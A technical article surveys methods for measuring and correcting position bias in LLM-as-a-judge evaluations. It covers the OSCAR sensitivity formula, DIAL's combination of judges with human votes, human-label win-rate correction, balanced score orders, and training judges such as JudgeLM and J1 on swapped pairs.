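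P(first slot wins) = σ(γ × (quality of first − quality of second) + β)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. γ is the judge's sensitivity, or how strongly it responds to a difference in quality, and β is its slot effect. The full model adds terms for response length and for whether a response comes from the judge's own model family. Fitting it to several judges at once gives one set of quality scores for the systems and a separate sensitivity and slot effect for each judge.

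When two responses are equally good, the judge picks the one shown first with probability σ(β). Let D be this probability minus the probability of picking the second, so D = 2σ(β) − 1. If the judge picks the first response 90% of the time, D is 0.8.

Now average the two orders. If one response is better than the other by x, its average chance of winning is

m(x) = ½ [σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)]

At x = 0 this is exactly one half, so averaging has removed the lean toward a slot. But the curve is also flatter. The slope of σ at β is σ(β)(1 − σ(β)), and it is the same at −β, so m(x) rises from one half with a slope of γσ(β)(1 − σ(β)). Near one half, a small change in probability changes the log-odds by four times as much. The judge's apparent sensitivity is therefore

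4γσ(β)(1 − σ(β)) = γ(1 − D²)

With D at 0.8, the apparent sensitivity is 36% of the true sensitivity. A quality difference that would give the better response 62% of the wins without a slot effect gives it only 55% after averaging. The judge can still tell the responses apart, but its slot preference is so strong that a modest difference in quality rarely changes the verdict.

The factor is exact only for nearly equal responses. Liu and colleagues prove that a fit without a slot effect still underestimates sensitivity over a wider range of quality differences. Unbalanced orders can make the underestimate larger. In one calculation, the true sensitivity and β were both 1, and the better response came first in 40% of comparisons. The fitted sensitivity was 0.53, compared with the 0.79 that the formula gives for balanced orders.

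The slot effects estimated in *BayesJudge* show how much sensitivity real judges could lose when both orders are averaged. On summaries, the effects were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values favour the second slot. The paper's model doubles these values in the log-odds, so according to the formula, the three judges would keep about 99%, 73% and 4% of their sensitivity after averaging.

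Discarding flips has the opposite effect. Write q for γx. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds that a consistent pair favours the better response are

σ(q + β)σ(q − β) / [σ(−q − β)σ(−q + β)] = e^(2q)

The slot effect cancels, but the log-odds are 2q instead of q, so a judge that would prefer the better response 60% of the time without a slot effect appears to prefer it 69% of the time.

If the model holds, neither distortion reverses the order of two systems compared by a single judge, because a better response still wins more often than a worse one. However, when researchers combine several judges and weight each one by its fitted sensitivity, they may give little weight to a judge that distinguishes quality well but has a strong slot preference.

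### How OSCAR did on real judges

Liu and colleagues tested the formula with verdicts from 18 judges on 45 systems, using one question for each of the 990 pairs of systems. They estimated the slot effects and the systems' quality from 594 questions. They then used 198 other questions to fit each judge's sensitivity twice, once without a slot effect and once with the slot effect already estimated.

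Three judges gave no usable ratio between the two sensitivities. Sensitivity was higher for 14 of the other 15 once the model included position, although the increase was statistically clear for only six. Llama 4 Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The observed ratios closely followed the predicted value of 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale, and were on average 1.03 times that value.

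Most judges lost little sensitivity when the researchers averaged the two orders. The typical judge kept 93% of its position-adjusted sensitivity, while Llama 4 Scout kept 54%. The correction also can't recover information that a judge's choices don't contain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which picked the first response more than 99% of the time, had an estimated sensitivity of zero even after the adjustment.

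Across four datasets, adding position to the model reduced its prediction error (log loss) on new verdicts by 14–23%. On three of the datasets, it also changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivity. But better predictions of a judge's verdicts don't necessarily bring better agreement with people. When the researchers used the systems' scores to predict human votes on MT-Bench, adding position reduced the error by only 1.5%.

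On MT-Bench, the judges' combined verdicts ranked Anthropic's claude-v1 first before the adjustment. Afterwards, GPT-4 came first and all six systems were in the same order as in a ranking from 1,689 human votes. Spearman's rho rose from 0.94 to 1.00. The adjustment corrected only one pair out of 15, equivalent to a rise in tau from 0.87 to 1, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence that OSCAR improves rankings in general.

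In simulations with a known correct order, OSCAR's average tau-b rose from 0.83 with 1,000 verdicts to 0.99 with 10,000. With 10,000 verdicts, it picked the best of eight systems in 96 of 100 runs, while a version that adjusted only for response length did so in 12. The simulations favour OSCAR because their verdicts come from the same kind of model that it fits, and their display order depends on length.

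A real judge's slot effect may vary between questions. Yagubyan found that GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first slot on some questions and the second on others. If such preferences cancel out, the fitted β is close to zero, so OSCAR makes almost no adjustment. The judge's sensitivity still looks too low, because strong slot preferences on individual questions hide small differences in quality.

### DIAL, slot effects and human votes

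Removing a slot effect shows what the judge prefers, which may differ from what people prefer. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) treat slot effects and disagreement with people as separate problems. They first use a Bradley–Terry model with a position term to estimate each judge's slot effect and its scores for the systems. They then adjust the combined scores using a limited number of human votes.

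The first step doesn't require every pair to appear in both orders. Suppose X comes first against Y, Y against Z, and Z against X. The log-odds that the first system wins are

X against Y: s_X − s_Y + b

Y against Z: s_Y − s_Z + b

Z against X: s_Z − s_X + b

Adding the three lines cancels the scores and leaves 3b, so the verdicts are enough to calculate the slot effect b. This doesn't work if every system is compared only with the same opponent and that opponent always comes first, because b then can't be separated from the opponent's strength. Showing some of those pairs in both orders solves the problem.

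Cai and colleagues don't fit the Bradley–Terry model to averaged verdicts because the average of two Bradley–Terry curves generally has a different shape, so no single set of scores fits the averages exactly.

For the second step, the simplest version of DIAL takes the judges' consensus scores and uses human votes only to set their scale. This requires estimating one number, rather than the 19 independent scores needed to rank 20 systems from human votes alone. If the consensus is right, the expected error from limited votes is about 19 times smaller. But changing the scale can't reorder the systems, except by reversing the whole ranking, so more human votes won't correct a mistake in the consensus.

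The adaptive version lets human votes change the consensus as well. It sets the judges' weight by estimating how well each weighting would predict a human vote left out of the fit. A flawed consensus can therefore lose influence as votes accumulate.

The researchers collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with every comparison in both orders. In one test, they used five order-sensitive judges and kept only 5% of the pairs swapped. A method that ignored position became much worse at predicting human votes, while DIAL's predictions stayed stable, even when the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose only by position.

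Judges help most when human votes are scarce. On Chatbot Arena, with 20 systems, a reliable ranking from human votes alone required about 800 votes. DIAL agreed well with the ranking from held-out human votes even with fewer than that. With more votes, a rival method that also combined judges with human votes had a tau between 0.017 and 0.056 higher than human votes alone, and the adaptive version of DIAL was within 0.013 of the rival's tau. Out of 190 pairs of systems, the rival's gain means that between two and five more pairs were in the same order as in the held-out ranking.

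### Correcting win rates with human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a judge's errors without trying to identify their cause. They compare some of its verdicts with human labels to estimate two rates. One, a, is how often the judge picks a system when people prefer it. The other, c, is how often the judge picks the opponent when people prefer the opponent. If the judge gives the system a win rate of p, the corrected win rate is

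(p + c − 1) / (a + c − 1)

Suppose a is 0.9, c is 0.7 and the judge reports a win rate of 60%. The corrected rate is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. When the display order is random, verdicts that flip with the order lower both a and c, so the formula also corrects for position bias pulling the win rate toward 50%. The correction doesn't change the judge's position consistency.

If a and c were the same for every system, the correction would change the win rates but not their order. Lee and colleagues estimate a and c separately for each system, so the correction can remove a judge's bias toward a particular system. This requires enough human labels for each system.

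They tested this on six systems from Chatbot Arena, splitting the human-labelled pairs at random 100 times. In the table, calibration labels are the pairs used to estimate a and c.

| Judge | Calibration labels | Tau before | Tau after | Exact order before | Exact order after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0.867 | 0.891 | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0.876 | 0.900 | 7% | 40% |
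| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 0.981 | 0.915 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 0.948 | 0.967 | 61% | 75% |

Before correction, Gemini 3 Flash never got the whole order right, so its average tau of 0.867 means that it reversed exactly one of the 15 pairs every time. The correction often fixed this, but average tau rose by only 0.024, so it must sometimes have added other errors. GPT-4.1 had little bias to remove, so with 10% of the labels, the noise in the estimates outweighed the benefit of the correction.

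Correction with 40% of the labels raised GPT-4.1's tau from 0.948 to 0.967. But removing those labels from the data used to rank the systems had already lowered the uncorrected tau from 0.981 to 0.948, so the corrected ranking was still worse than the uncorrected one on the larger set.

Someone with human labels could also compute win rates directly from them, without a judge. For the correction to give less noisy estimates than this, a judge that is equally accurate in both directions has to match the human labels at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues checked on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where its verdicts matched human preferences more closely. The 85% threshold is demanding, given that human labellers in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed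 with each other on 81% of pairs, excluding ties.

### Changing the order of scores

Judges that score one response at a time can be biased by the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tests a remedy that averages the judge's marks over a balanced set of orders. With five possible scores, it uses ten orders: the five rotations of 1 to 5 and the five rotations of 5 to 1. Each score therefore appears twice in each position. The paper compares this method with using ten random orders and with ten runs in the usual order.

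With four responses to each prompt, the balanced method and the fixed order produced different winners on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Tau between the two rankings averaged 0.65 to 0.85. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties, since averaging over ten different orders can give a response a mark of 3.4 where a fixed order keeps giving it 3. That would help explain why the winner changed on 21–38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge.

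When balancing changes the winner, people may not prefer the new one. Balancing significantly raised the correlation with human ratings in eight of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and made no clear difference in the other four. The largest gain was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on summaries. The gains came mainly with strongly biased judges.

Random orders did about as well as exactly balanced ones, and three orders gave roughly two thirds of the gain from ten. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8% of that gain, so the benefit came mostly from varying the order, not from extra runs. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias, but showing it worked examples of a very good and a very bad response reduced it by about a third.

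When a prompt asks for marks on several criteria at once, such as coherence and relevance, the order of the criteria also matters. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average mark by up to 0.8 points out of 5. Balancing the order of the scores does not correct this, so if a prompt lists both scores and criteria, both lists need to be shuffled.

### Training a judge on swapped pairs

Training can make the judge itself more consistent, so it needs only one run per pair afterwards. Zhu and colleagues trained models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on 100,000 judgements by GPT-4. For each pair of answers, they could add a copy with the answers and GPT-4's scores swapped. The same answer is then correct in both orders, so a model that relies on position gets one of the two orders wrong.

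JudgeLM agreed with its teacher, GPT-4, more than 90% of the time. That shows how well it learned to imitate GPT-4, whose verdicts can depend on the order of the answers. If GPT-4 chose an answer because it came first, swapping the answers in the training example teaches JudgeLM to choose that answer in both orders, which makes it more consistent without correcting GPT-4's mistake.

Whitehouse and colleagues measured the effect of swapped examples separately when they trained J1, a family of judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They used reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs in which one response was deliberately worse. They trained one version on each pair in a single random order and another on both orders, with a reward for each correct verdict. They rewarded a third version only when its verdicts were correct in both orders.

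The table shows results on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. Average accuracy covers both display orders and counts a tie as half right. The last row for each size shows a judge that scores each response alone, so it has ties instead of flips.

| Judge | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: flips or ties | PPE: average accuracy | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flips or ties | JudgeBench: average accuracy |
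|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 54.4% | 32.3% | 37.4% | 54.9% |
| J1 8B, single order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 58.0% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 53.9% |
| J1 8B, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% | 57.3% |
| J1 8B, rewarded only if right in both | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% | 45.4% | 26.0% | 58.5% |
| J1 8B, separate scores | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% | 57.7% | 8.0% | 61.7% |
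| J1 70B, both orders | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% | 60.0% | 20.6% | 70.8% |
| J1 70B, separate scores | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% | 60.0% | 16.6% | 68.3% |

Training on both orders reduced flips on JudgeBench from 32.9% to 27.7% but had no effect on PPE. The stricter reward reduced flips on both benchmarks, and its flip rate on PPE was eight percentage points lower than with training on both orders.

However, the judge's average accuracy on PPE didn't improve as flips became less common. It went from 58.8% to 58.3%. Of the eight percentage points of flips that disappeared, about five became verdicts that were right in both orders, and three became verdicts that were wrong in both.

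The gain in agreement with human preferences is also modest. On 10,200 pairs with votes from Chatbot Arena, training on both orders raised the 8B judge's agreement with voters from 56.4% to 60.3%. The 70B judge's agreement rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%, although the share of JudgeBench pairs it got right in both orders rose from 48.6% to 60.0%. These tests score individual verdicts, so they don't show how training would change tau for a ranking of systems.

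Work on training judges to reduce bias continued in 2026. Cai and colleagues cite FairJudge and a method by Zhou, Huang and colleagues as recent examples, but don't compare either with DIAL.

### Scoring each response alone

Whitehouse and colleagues used the same pairs to train a judge that scores each response separately, so swapping the order of two responses can't flip its verdict. They rewarded the judge when it gave the better response a higher score out of ten. Ranking many responses this way takes one run per response instead of one per pair.

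The 8B separate scorer judged 53.8% of PPE pairs correctly in both orders, against 43.9% for the best pairwise judge. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that separate scoring is better by this measure. But the measure counts every verdict that flips with the order as a failure, and the separate scorer has few ties. The two 8B judges had almost equal average accuracy on PPE, at 58.5% and 58.3%, and the 70B pairwise judge was slightly ahead of its separate counterpart on both datasets. Much of the apparent advantage of separate scoring comes from how the measure treats flips, though the 8B separate scorer did have a real lead of about three points on JudgeBench.

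Running a separate scorer several times and averaging its marks reduces ties, at the price of more runs.

The better way to rank systems depends on the judge. In Gao and colleagues' tests on Arena Hard, GPT-4o did better when it scored each response separately, but Llama 3.1 70B did much better when it compared responses in pairs, even though response order could affect only the paired comparisons.
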